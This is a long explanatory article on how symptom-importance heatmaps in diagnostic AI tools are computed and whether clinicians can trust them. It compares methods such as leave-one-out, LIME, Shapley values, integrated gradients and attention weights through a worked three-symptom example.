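# Symptom Importance Heatmaps in AI Diagnosis: How They Are Made and Whether Clinicians Can Rely on Them

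## What a symptom heatmap shows and what readers take it to mean

Computer programs have suggested diagnoses to doctors for more than forty years. Some also display a symptom heatmap, which colours the patient's symptoms to show how much each one counted towards a suggested diagnosis. The screen typically lists the patient's findings on one side and ranks possible diagnoses on the other. When the clinician selects a diagnosis, the findings that raised its score turn a warm colour and those that lowered it turn a cool one, with deeper shades for larger effects.

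Suppose a patient has chest pain that comes on with exertion and gets worse on breathing in. If the clinician selects angina, the heatmap might show "pain on exertion" in dark red and "worse on breathing in" in pale blue. If the clinician selects pulmonary embolism instead (a clot in the arteries of the lung), "worse on breathing in" could well turn red, since such a clot often causes that kind of pain. The colour therefore depends on both the finding and the selected diagnosis. It represents an attribution, which is a number that measures how much one input of a model contributed to one output.

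### Reading the colours and the gaps

LIRICAL, an open-source program for rare genetic diseases, produces a real display close to this one. The user enters the patient's abnormalities, and those an examination has ruled out, in a standard vocabulary called the Human Phenotype Ontology. For each of the leading candidate diseases, the program draws one bar per finding. The bar's length is the base-10 logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how common the finding is among people with the disease and among people in general. A bar two units long therefore means a ratio of 100. The developers' worked example is a simulated patient with an inherited disorder of the hair and nails. Blue bars support the correct diagnosis, the composite score is 8.951 (a ratio of almost 900 million), and the program puts the probability of that disease close to 100%. Nicolaides-Baraitser syndrome, third on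 the list, gets 3.6%, and red bars mark several findings not characteristic of it.

The Jackson Laboratory's tutorial for ClintLR, a graphical program that runs LIRICAL, describes green bars for findings that count towards a disease and red bars for those that count against it, so red has the opposite meaning to the one in the warm-and-cool scheme above. *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* describes a model of the risk that a patient will come back to the emergency department within 30 days. Its charts for single patients use bars that run right for higher risk and left for lower risk. In its summary plot, red means that the patient's value for that feature was high, whether that raised or lowered the risk.

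The meaning of "against", like that of colour, varies between tools. Infermedica, a company whose symptom-checking engine other developers build into their own products, offers a function that sorts a patient's answers into "reasons for" a condition, "reasons against" it and unconfirmed findings, without weights. Infermedica's *Explain* defines reasons against as findings that would have supported the condition but that the patient reported as absent. None of the three lists covers a symptom that is present and points away from the disease, which LIRICAL would mark with a red bar. In the company's own example, a 40-year-old man with chest pain answers "present" to five items and "unknown" to seven. The function lists all five present items as reasons for the condition, none as reasons against, and only five of the seven unknown items as unconfirmed. It omits the other two, presumably because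 the engine does not link them to that condition.

A missing entry can therefore mean several things, and few of them are that the symptom did not matter. By default, LIRICAL gives details only for the top ten diagnoses, or for more if others exceed a probability of 1%. The software behind *Visualizing Risk Prediction Models*, an early set of coloured charts of patient-specific contributions, lets the designer choose which contributions to draw as zero. According to Infermedica's *Condition details*, the engine returns three empty lists, with the usual success code, when the patient's age or sex is incomplete or when the condition is not among those it recommended. If a developer displays those empty lists as grey symptoms, the heatmap will show no contribution where no explanation was available.

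Even a correct colour depends on the baseline, the patient or set of patients against which a method measures an attribution, and the screen may not show what that baseline is. LIRICAL's baseline is the background population. *Curation and expansion of the Human Phenotype Ontology for systemic autoinflammatory diseases* describes how the program uses the frequency of each finding among patients with the disease and its frequency in that population. If 80% of people with a disease have a finding, against 1% of the general population, the ratio is 80 and the bar is 1.9 units long. If the same patient is instead compared with the other patients of a specialist clinic, 40% of whom have the finding, the ratio for the same disease drops to 2 and the bar to 0.3.

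SHAP, a family of attribution methods particularly common for tabular data, usually has a different baseline. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) showed Dutch clinicians a version in which the scores start from the model's mean prediction over a dataset. Positive values raise the prediction from that mean and negative values lower it, ending at the prediction for this patient. A blue symptom on such a display lowers the score relative to an average patient in that dataset, who may be much sicker than the average person.

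### The tools and what goes into them

The oldest tools that can include a symptom heatmap are differential-diagnosis generators, which take a list of findings and return a ranked list of diseases. *Learning from the experts* (2018) uses a descendant of Internist-1, which Miller and colleagues described in 1982. The findings in this descendant can be symptoms, physical signs, laboratory results, demographic facts or items of medical history. Experts gave each link between a finding and a disease two numbers. The evoking strength measures how strongly the finding suggests the disease, and the frequency measures how often patients with the disease have the finding. Each finding also has an "import", which measures how important it is to explain that finding in any patient who has it. Chest pain has a high import and headache has a lower one, so a good list of diagnoses for a patient with both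 should be based more on the chest pain.

Symptom checkers typically take the patient through a structured interview and return conditions ranked by likelihood, though health professionals can use them too, as *Diagnostic Performance of an App-Based Symptom Checker in Mental Disorders* notes. Infermedica's engine takes age, sex and a list of findings with an answer for each. The records in *DDXPlus* (2022), a public dataset for systems of this kind, are more detailed. One record describes a 55-year-old woman with acid reflux whose only complaint is pain, which is recorded as its character, its locations, an intensity of 4 out of 10, how precisely she can locate it and how fast it came on. If a model receives these answers separately, each can have its own attribution. The heatmap's designer then has to decide whether to give the pain one colour or to colour each answer separately. The two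 designs will look quite different when some of the answers raise the score for a diagnosis and others lower it.

Risk models built on health records predict one outcome from a patient's measurements and history. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) built a prototype that uses seven blood values to estimate the risk of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. They showed the SHAP bars for one patient to 15 German heart specialists, including nurses. Blood values are not strictly symptoms, but the bars work in the same way as a symptom heatmap, and the clinicians' reactions to them apply fairly well to symptom heatmaps too.

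Language models take the patient's own words as input. Google Research's *SymptomAI*, for example, is a set of experimental agents that interview people about their symptoms and offer a differential diagnosis. A heatmap of free text colours individual words. *An Advanced NLP Framework for Automated Medical Diagnosis with DeBERTa* (2025) gives an example in which a patient writes of high fever, red spots and rashes all over the body, fatigue and loss of appetite, and the model classifies the case as chickenpox. The paper's heatmap shows attention weights, which govern how much the model draws on each word while it processes the others. The paper presents the map as a demonstration that the model "identifies and prioritizes key symptoms", but the map covers one sentence from one patient, and a doctor asked to underline the important words would have marked much the same ones.

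These tools differ in how directly their colours reflect the calculation. LIRICAL's bars show the quantities the program uses to compute its answer. A forest of decision trees or a neural network has no such separate quantity for each symptom. After the model makes its prediction, another method has to estimate how much each symptom contributed, and that estimate can be wrong even when the prediction is right.

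### Faithful, plausible, or both

Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation shows what drives the model's output. Plausibility is how correct an explanation looks to a clinician, whether or not it is faithful.

The clearest examples of heatmaps that are faithful to the model but look implausible, or the reverse, come from image heatmaps, which colour regions of a scan. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, describes models that seemed to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays but relied on the drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The drain was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being valid clinical evidence for it. A heatmap that highlighted the drain would look absurd to a radiologist but would correctly show what the model used. The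 review also describes an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues randomised the learned parameters of image models step by step. Several widely used methods kept producing similar heatmaps after the models had lost what they had learned. Edges and textures in the image largely determined these heatmaps, so a map could highlight the right part of the image while providing almost no information about the model.

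A table of patient data could easily contain a cue like the chest drain. Haas and colleagues defined decompensation by entries in the medical record and confirmed these by checking that the patient had received furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid. They gave the model only the seven blood values as inputs. If they had also included the medication list, the model could have learned to predict decompensation from furosemide, and a faithful heatmap would then have shown the treatment as the leading sign of the disease.

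An odd colour can therefore mean either that the model uses something it should not or that the attribution method has misrepresented a sensible model. The heatmap alone cannot show which. A colour that looks right is ambiguous too, and readers are less likely to check it.

Clinicians nonetheless tend to judge these displays by plausibility. One cardiologist told Haas and colleagues that the top-ranked blood value, NT-proBNP, a standard marker of strain on the heart, "matches what I would have guessed at first glance", and ten of the 15 participants said that the SHAP display agreed with their own view of the case. A chart copied from a cardiology textbook, with no model behind it, would have passed the same check. Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*, followed 112 developers and clinicians as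 they designed an explanation display together, and found that developers wanted to understand the model while clinicians wanted clinical plausibility. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* adds, from the same study, that developers took the data as their source of truth and hoped for new patterns, while clinicians looked to the individual patient and relied on established knowledge.

Developers also rely on plausibility. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features*, which describes a model that detects thickened heart muscle from heart tracings, calls the match between the model's attributions and established knowledge "reassuring". Infermedica says that one benefit of its reasons for and against is that they increase the credibility of the results. If there are separate grounds to think the attributions are faithful, a plausible map suggests that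 the model relies on sensible features. Without those grounds, it mostly shows that the map matches established knowledge.

### Three claims in one colour

A clinician who sees "pain on exertion" in red beside "angina" can read at least three claims into the colour: that the symptom strongly influenced the model's suggestion, that it is good evidence that the patient has angina, and that seeing it highlighted will help her notice when the suggestion is wrong. Each of these claims could be true even if the others were false.

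The claim about the model is a claim of faithfulness. It can be checked against mathematical results on what a given score can and cannot express, and by testing the model. One test removes a symptom marked red to see whether the suggestion changes. Another uses a model trained so that the true cause of its suggestions is known in advance. For LIRICAL, the claim holds almost by construction. For a neural network, it has to be tested, and neither a clinician's approval nor high diagnostic accuracy can replace the test.

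The claim about the patient has to rest on medical evidence of how often people with and without the disease have the symptom, and how likely the disease was to begin with. Even LIRICAL's bars are not enough, because they leave out the starting probability. Beckwith, Danis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization* that the program's first version gave every disease the same probability before it considered any findings. Suppose a finding has a likelihood ratio of 100. If the disease affects one in 10,000 of the people who come to the clinic, the finding alone raises the probability to about 1%. If it affects one in 20, the probability rises to about 84%. The bar is two units long in both cases. ClintLR has a slider that lets the clinician raise the starting probability of a disease she suspects.

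In models that learn from hospital records, a variable can also predict an outcome because of what doctors have already done. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a systematic review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found some form of explanation in 64 studies. The top-ranked variables were often clinically plausible, but several, such as the dose of drugs that raise blood pressure, may reflect the severity of the illness or the response to treatment. The review warns that feature importance does not establish causality. Röber and colleagues likewise note that people often take explanations to imply causes. Readers quickly go from interpreting the model to drawing conclusions about the patient and treatment. One of the cardiologists whom Haas and colleagues interviewed said of the SHAP bars, "I'd factor this into medication dosing". The bars described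 how a random forest had arrived at a percentage. That model was trained on data from 118 patients, and the researchers themselves considered it unfit for clinical use.

Only experiments with clinicians can support the claim that the display helps them catch errors. Such experiments must include some wrong suggestions and some participants who work without the colours. Even a faithful heatmap may not reveal an error. Suppose the man with chest pain has a clot in his lung and the program ranks angina first. The heatmap accurately marks "pain on exertion" in red, just as it would if angina were correct. The display can expose an error only when it highlights something odd, as it did with the chest drain, and many wrong diagnoses rest on ordinary symptoms. It may even make matters worse. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes a "white box paradox", in which persuasive explanations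 of incorrect advice create undeserved trust in it, and Röber and colleagues expect simple displays to strengthen confirmation bias when they match what the user already believes. The sepsis review found few studies that showed how explanations would change what clinicians do.

Interviews and trust ratings do not directly test any of these claims, but they show how people read the display. When Haas and colleagues asked what the SHAP bars conveyed about the prediction's reliability, nine of the 15 participants responded favourably. SHAP bars contain no information about reliability, because they divide a wrong prediction among the patient's findings in the same way as a correct one.

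## How the importance scores are computed

A model with three symptoms is enough to show how the main methods work and why they disagree. Suppose a program starts at a probability of 0.1, adds 0.6 if the patient has symptom A or symptom B, and adds 0.2 if the patient has symptom C. Having both A and B adds no more than having one of them. With 1 for a symptom that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the model is

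f = 0.1 + 0.6 × (A or B) + 0.2 × C

and a patient with all three symptoms gets 0.9. A model can easily learn an "A or B" rule when a questionnaire covers one complaint twice, for example as "breathless on stairs" and "breathless on exertion".

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) sorts the methods partly by how much access to the model they need. LIME and KernelSHAP work on any model, because they only run it on altered versions of the patient's data and record the outputs. TreeSHAP works only on decision trees, and integrated gradients need a model with gradients, such as a neural network. A hospital that licenses a closed diagnostic tool can at best use LIME, KernelSHAP or a simpler method.

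### Models that already add up symptom by symptom

In logistic regression each symptom has its own term, so the scores need no separate method. The model adds up a weight for each symptom and treats the total as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of disease:

log-odds = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In a linear model, symptom j contributes wⱼxⱼ to the score when the baseline is a patient with no symptoms. Here wⱼ is the symptom's weight, and xⱼ is 1 if the patient has the symptom and 0 if not. When the baseline is the average patient, the contribution is wⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ), where mⱼ is the share of patients who have the symptom. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that this second expression is the symptom's SHAP value if the inputs are independent.

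If a symptom has a weight of 1.5 and 40% of patients have it, someone with the symptom scores +0.9 relative to the average patient, and someone without it scores −0.6. Relative to a patient with no symptoms, the same two people score 1.5 and 0. As with LIRICAL's bars, how much these scores change the probability depends on the starting probability.

Naive Bayes models have exact terms too. For each disease, such a model stores the share of patients who have each symptom, and it multiplies these shares as if the symptoms occurred independently within the disease. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Nushra, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Controlled Structure-Preserving Augmentation and Template-Aware Evaluation for Bangla Symptom-Based Disease Prediction*, use such a model for 85 diseases and 172 yes/no symptoms, and score each symptom by comparing the top-ranked disease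 with the runner-up. If p is the share of patients with the top disease who have the symptom, and q is the share for the runner-up, the symptom contributes

log(p / q) if it is present, and log((1 − p) / (1 − q)) if it is absent.

With p at 90% and q at 30%, a patient who has the symptom gets +1.10 for it and a patient who lacks it gets −1.95, so its absence counts for more than its presence. If 90% of patients with the runner-up disease also had the symptom, both scores would be zero. Because the baseline is the runner-up, a symptom can lose its colour when a different disease moves into second place.

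Two technical choices also affect these scores. The first is smoothing, a small count that developers add so that a symptom never recorded with a disease does not get a probability of zero. On one split of the data, Nushra and colleagues raised accuracy from 59% to 97% by lowering this count from 1 to 0.01. If a runner-up disease has two training profiles and neither includes the symptom, the same change lowers its q from 25% to about 0.5%. With p still at 90%, the symptom's score rises from 1.3 to 5.2. The second choice is how to treat missing data. The researchers set the dataset's three missing entries to "absent". This hardly matters for three entries, but in a clinic, where most symptoms go unasked, the same rule would give scores to symptoms that nobody asked the patient about.

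All these scores come with the prediction and need no extra computation if the developer has the weights or the stored shares. LIRICAL's bars are scores of this kind. "Exact" means only that the scores reproduce the model's arithmetic. If a naive Bayes model counts breathlessness twice because the questionnaire does, its scores will accurately show two strong symptoms. A sum of separate terms also cannot express the "A or B" rule. Forests of trees and neural networks can learn the rule, but they then have no separate term for A.

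### Removing one symptom at a time

The leave-one-out score is the simplest substitute. The developer runs the model on the patient, sets one symptom to absent, runs it again and takes the difference:

score of symptom i = f(patient) − f(patient without i)

For the patient with all three symptoms, removing A alone leaves the probability at 0.9, because B still adds 0.6. Removing B alone has the same result, because A still adds 0.6. Removing C lowers the probability to 0.7. The scores are therefore 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.2 for C, and the heatmap colours only C. Yet removing A and B together lowers the probability to 0.3.

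Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe the same failure in a small neural network with two inputs. Either input alone drives the output to its maximum, so when both are on, switching one off has no effect. They call this saturation. It makes a symptom's score depend heavily on what else the patient reported. If the patient had never mentioned B, A would have scored 0.6.

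The method only requires running the model n + 1 times for n symptoms, so a list of 20 symptoms takes 21 runs. Shrikumar and colleagues count the repeated runs as a drawback, but they worked with images and DNA sequences, which usually have many more inputs. The scores are easy to explain, since each is a change in probability that the reader could reproduce. However, they need not add up to the difference in probability between this patient and one without symptoms. Here the scores total 0.2, while that difference is 0.8. The developer must also decide how to remove a symptom. An engine such as Infermedica's accepts "unknown" as an answer, and changing "present" to "unknown" may well have a smaller effect than changing it to "absent".

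### LIME fits a straight line to similar patients

LIME removes many symptoms at once, in random combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain any classifier. The software creates several thousand variants of the patient, each with a random selection of the symptoms deleted, and runs the model on all of them. It gives each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real patient. It then fits a linear formula

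g = c₀ + c₁z₁ + … + cₙzₙ

in which zᵢ is 1 if the variant keeps symptom i and 0 if not, choosing the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared difference between g and the model's output. The coefficients are the scores. Usually the software also limits the formula to the K most useful symptoms, which it selects before the final fit.

The weight of a variant is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the patient and σ is a width the user chooses. In the three-symptom example, the choice of σ determines which symptom scores highest. With only eight combinations, one can fit the line to all of them. If σ is so large that all eight count equally, A and B score 0.3 each and C scores 0.2. If σ is small enough that each deleted symptom cuts a variant's weight to a quarter, A and B score 0.12 each, and C scores highest, still at 0.2. As σ shrinks further, the scores for A and B approach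 zero and LIME's result approaches the leave-one-out result.

Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's usual settings are heuristic, so the scores may not add up to the prediction. This happens in the example, where the fitted line with equal weights gives the patient a "probability" of 1.05, while the model gives 0.9.

LIME only requires the ability to run the model, and it is reasonably fast. Ribeiro and colleagues report that, with 5,000 variants, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from an image network took about ten minutes. They also acknowledge that a straight line may not fit if the model's output curves sharply even close to the patient. The software can detect this by measuring how well the line fits the variants, and a display could show that figure next to the colours.

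### Shapley values average over every order

Leave-one-out measures each symptom's effect when it is added after all the others. A Shapley value averages the effect over all the orders in which the symptoms could be added. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for computing these values, Štrumbelj and Kononenko first proposed in 2010 that the rule be used to explain predictions.

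The method changes the baseline patient's symptoms to those of the real patient one at a time and records how far each change moves the output. It repeats this for every order and averages the results for each symptom. Three symptoms have six orders. If the baseline patient has no symptoms, A adds 0.6 in the three orders where it comes before B and nothing in the three where it comes after, so its average is 0.3. B's average is also 0.3. C adds 0.2 in every order, so its average is 0.2. The three scores add up to 0.8, the gap between the outputs for this patient and the baseline.

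The general formula groups together the orders that lead to the same comparison:

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of symptoms that does not include i. |S| is the number of symptoms in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the symptoms in S have the patient's values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the symptoms in which the symptoms in S, and no others, come before i.

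The number of sets doubles with each extra symptom, which soon makes the computation impractical. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, puts the practical limit at about 20 inputs, or roughly a million sets. The 172 symptoms of the Bangla dataset would need about 6 × 10⁵¹. A baseline with no symptoms greatly reduces the number, because the symptoms that the patient lacks never change. A patient with five positive findings then needs only 32 runs. With a population as the baseline, the calculation has to include every symptom on the list.

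KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets around the limit by sampling. It fits the same kind of line as LIME but weights the variants differently. A variant that keeps k of n symptoms gets the weight

(n − 1) / ( C(n, k) × k × (n − k) )

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k symptoms from n. The weight is infinite for the variant that keeps everything and the one that keeps nothing, which forces the line through both the patient and the baseline. In between, the most informative variants are those that keep almost all the symptoms or almost none. With 20 symptoms, a variant that keeps one of them has almost 50,000 times the weight of a variant that keeps ten. Lundberg and Lee prove that a fit to all the variants gives exactly the Shapley values. In practice the software fits a sample, so the scores are estimates. Like LIME, KernelSHAP needs only the ability to run the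 model.

Decision trees don't require sampling. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presented TreeSHAP, which goes down each tree once and tracks the proportion of all sets of symptoms that would reach each leaf. The running time, which previously doubled with each added symptom, now grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds on a model with 1,000 trees of depth ten and 100 inputs. The method needs access to the trees themselves, which the developer has but the hospital may not.

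TreeSHAP replaced an older method that credited symptoms only in the order the tree split on them. Lundberg and colleagues show the flaw in the older method by comparing two small trees. In the first, the risk score is 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, and the tree splits on fever first. In the second, cough adds a further 10 points and the tree splits on cough first. Cough matters more in the second tree, but for a patient with both symptoms, the older method lowers cough's importance score from 40 to 25, while its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35. The researchers also described the first tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them how much of the risk score's 60-point rise above the average was due to each symptom. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the SHAP values.

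### Changing the baseline changes the ranking

The Shapley values so far use a person with no symptoms as the baseline. The baseline could instead be a population in which each symptom occurs independently in half of the people. Three quarters of this population have A or B, so the average prediction is 0.1 + 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.65, which leaves only 0.25 to divide among the same patient's symptoms.

If A comes before B, the chance that "A or B" holds rises from 75% to 100%, which adds 0.15. If A comes after B, it adds nothing. A's average is therefore 0.075, and so is B's. The chance of C rises from 50% to 100%, which adds 0.1 in every order. C is now the top symptom, although neither the model nor the patient has changed. A and B explain why this patient's probability is so much higher than a healthy person's. But most people in this population have A or B, so C explains slightly more than either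 A or B about why the patient's probability is higher than theirs.

A population baseline also colours symptoms that the patient does not have. Suppose a patient has A and C but not B, and the predicted probability is again 0.9. If the absence of B comes first, the chance of "A or B" drops from 75% to 50% and the prediction drops by 0.15. If A comes first, the absence of B makes no difference, so B's average is −0.075. A adds 0.15 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes after B, an average of 0.225. C still gets 0.1. The heatmap shows B in pale blue, which a clinician would naturally read as "the absence of B lowers the risk", but the model's output would stay at 0.9 if this patient developed B. If the baseline were a patient with no symptoms, B would get a score of zero.

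Sarpong and Commey give a similar example with a model that needs two findings together. Each finding gets half the credit against a baseline with neither, but the second gets all of it against a baseline that already has the first. They consider each answer valid for its own baseline. They also cite evidence that explanations disagree beyond toy models. In a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

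A population baseline raises a further problem when symptoms tend to occur together. Under Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP values, if the patient has a fever, the software should fill in the other symptoms as they occur among people with a fever. Their approximation assumes that the symptoms are independent and fills them in from the whole population. *shapr* calls the first version conditional Shapley values and the second marginal Shapley values.

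The versions can give quite different heatmaps. In a modified example, the 0.6 depends on A alone, and half the population have both A and B while the rest have neither. For the patient with all three symptoms, the marginal values are 0.3 for A and 0 for B. The conditional values are 0.15 each, because finding B is as informative about the output as finding A, even though the model never uses B.

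Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found this effect in a model that predicts the progression of diabetes. They trained it on ten variables from 442 patients, but the finished model used only three: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional values also gave credit to the other seven. They also found that when measurements are continuous and no two patients have exactly the same value for any variable, a strict conditional calculation gives all ten variables the same score. Smoothing the data avoids this, but the scores then depend on the amount of smoothing.

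Marginal values require running the model on combinations that may never occur in reality, such as a man with a symptom of pregnancy, and *shapr* warns that the model's output for such cases has little practical relevance. *InstaSHAP* (2025) says that marginal and single-baseline methods give too much weight to the model's algebra and too little to the statistics of the data. Conditional values avoid impossible patients, but *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the distribution they need is usually unknown and has to be estimated, which adds another source of error.

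Marginal values seem the better match for a heatmap meant to show what drives the model, since they at least give zero to a symptom the model ignores. Names are an unreliable guide to what a tool computes. Sarpong and Commey use "interventional" for the marginal version, while *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses the same word for a third version, which fills in missing values from a causal model. TreeSHAP can compute either marginal values or a version that depends on how the training patients are distributed along the tree's branches. Sundararajan and Najmi found the original paper unclear on this point and had to email one of its authors.

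### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly. Neural network software can compute the gradients for all the inputs in one backward pass, so gradient-based scoring takes the least computation for a large network. It requires access to the network's internals, and it does not work on forests of decision trees, because their output changes in steps.

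In the example, if each symptom can take any value between 0 and 1 and "A or B" is written as A + B − A × B, the gradient for A is 0.6 × (1 − B). This is zero for the patient with all three symptoms, so the scores are 0, 0 and 0.2, the same as with leave-one-out. Saturation again causes the zeros. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simpler case, in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although that input is the only reason the output is not zero.

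Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the patient x:

score of i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

On the path from a patient with no symptoms to the actual patient, the gradient for A at a fraction α of the way is 0.6 × (1 − α), which averages 0.3. The scores are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the same as the Shapley values for that baseline, and they add up to the full 0.8. Computing them takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations per prediction.

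The two methods can give different results. Suppose a model's output is the lower of two severity ratings, and the patient's ratings are 1 and 3 against a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the rating of 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. They also worry that computing Shapley values involves running the model on mixtures of patient and baseline unlike anything in its training data. Integrated gradients, their own method, have much the same problem with yes/no symptoms, because halfway along the path from baseline to patient, every symptom the patient reported is half present, which is never the case in a training record.

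Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT method needs less computation because it sends the difference from a reference input backwards through the network in a single pass. They advise users to choose the reference by deciding what they want to measure differences against. *ISeeU* (2019), which uses DeepLIFT to explain predictions of death in intensive care, notes that the reference can come from medical knowledge or be the average of the inputs. These two choices could produce very different heatmaps. The average intensive-care patient is gravely ill, so if the average is the reference, a blood pressure that would alarm a doctor might get no colour.

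### Attention weights

Attention weights govern how much a language model draws on each word. The model already computes them for every prediction, but only someone with access to its internals can read them. They are never negative, so as symptom scores they cannot mark a symptom as evidence against a diagnosis. In an ordinary classifier, they also stay the same whichever diagnosis the clinician selects. A large model has many sets of attention weights, one for each attention unit in each layer, so the designer has to pick one or average them.

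Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain a model's predictions at all. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested models on a range of language tasks and found that the weights often did not correlate with importance scores computed from gradients. They also found very different weights that led to the same prediction. If "fever" can receive most of the attention or almost none without changing the diagnosis, it is hard to read an attention heatmap as the reason for that diagnosis.

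Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the first paper had detached the weights from the parts of the model that compute them and altered each one freely, which cannot happen in a working model. They instead trained whole models to produce alternative weights. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) summarises their position as follows: attention is one explanation of the output but not the only one, and the earlier work had not shown it to be useless.

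That defence is fairly weak support for a symptom heatmap, because a clinician who sees "fever" in dark red takes it to be the reason for the suggestion, and even the defenders of attention claim less than that. There is also some evidence that raw attention weights are not the best way to rank words. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that when Serrano and Smith removed words to see how soon the decision flipped, rankings that combined attention with its gradient did better than attention alone. An attention map like the one in the chickenpox example therefore needs a separate test before anyone treats it as an attribution.

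### From scores to colours

Once the scores are computed, the designer has to convert them into colours. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a patient whom a model has diagnosed with flu, showing sneezing and headache in green as support for the diagnosis and "no fatigue" in red as evidence against it. For images, they show only the regions that support the label and grey out the rest. A symptom heatmap that showed only supporting evidence would hide "no fatigue".

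The usual first step is scaling. If the designer gives the patient's largest score the darkest shade and shades the others in proportion, the three-symptom example looks like this:

| Method and baseline | Scores for A, B, C | Depth of colour for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 0.2 | 0%, 0%, 100% |
| LIME, each removal cuts the weight to a quarter | 0.12, 0.12, 0.2 | 60%, 60%, 100% |
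| Shapley, patient with no symptoms | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 100%, 100%, 67% |
| Shapley, population | 0.075, 0.075, 0.1 | 75%, 75%, 100% |

This scaling hides the size of the scores. The darkest red stands for 0.3 in one row and 0.1 in another, and a patient whose largest score was 0.001 would get the same red. A fixed scale for all patients would prevent this, but most symptoms would then be too pale to tell apart easily. The colours also depend on the unit. With logistic regression, a given symptom keeps the same colour if scores are in log-odds, but if they are changes in probability, its colour also depends on the patient's other findings.

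Designers often add a cut-off to keep the display readable. With the population baseline and a cut-off of 0.08, A and B turn grey and only C stays red, even though removing A and B together would lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.3 and removing C would lower it only to 0.7. A list of the top k symptoms can hide important symptoms in the same way, and it also has to break ties. If the list has room for one symptom and the baseline is a patient without any, A and B tie for first place, and which one the clinician sees may depend on the order of the questionnaire.

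A heatmap can also lose the plus or minus sign of a score. Sarpong and Commey note that gradient maps can be signed or absolute. If the designer uses absolute values, the patient without B gets a pale red for B, which suggests that a symptom she does not have supports the diagnosis. Combining several answers about the same pain into one colour can instead hide their influence, because scores of +0.2 and −0.2 cancel out and the pain turns grey.

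Sarpong and Commey argue that every heatmap needs a statement of the assumptions behind it. For a symptom display, one line of text could cover much of this by giving the method, the baseline, the score that the darkest shade represents and the cut-off, but it could not add information that the scores leave out. In the example, a clinician most needs to know that either A or B is enough, which one colour per symptom cannot show. Lundberg and colleagues extended TreeSHAP to compute interaction values for pairs of symptoms, and these values do contain that information. With a symptom-free patient as the baseline, A and B would each have a main effect of 0.6, and the pair would have an interaction of −0.6, which cancels the double counting. With 20 symptoms there are 190 pairs, far more than a row of coloured symptoms can show.

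## What mathematics can and cannot guarantee about the scores

When methods disagree about the same patient, Shapley values have the strongest formal claim to be right. They are the only way to divide a prediction among symptoms that satisfies four rules, or axioms. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. Two symptoms that have the same effect in every combination of other symptoms must get the same score. A symptom that never changes the output must get zero. And if a model is the sum of two others, each symptom's score must be the sum of its scores in those two.

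The axioms rule out some real faults. Scores that add up cannot leave part of the prediction unexplained, as leave-one-out scores can, and equal treatment stops a symptom from gaining credit merely because a decision tree splits on it first. But Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) point out in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that the axioms yield a unique set of scores only for a given value function, and that the set differs from one value function to another. A value function is the rule that assigns an output to a patient when only some of the symptoms are known. Marginal and conditional Shapley values use different value functions, and the axioms do not determine which is right.

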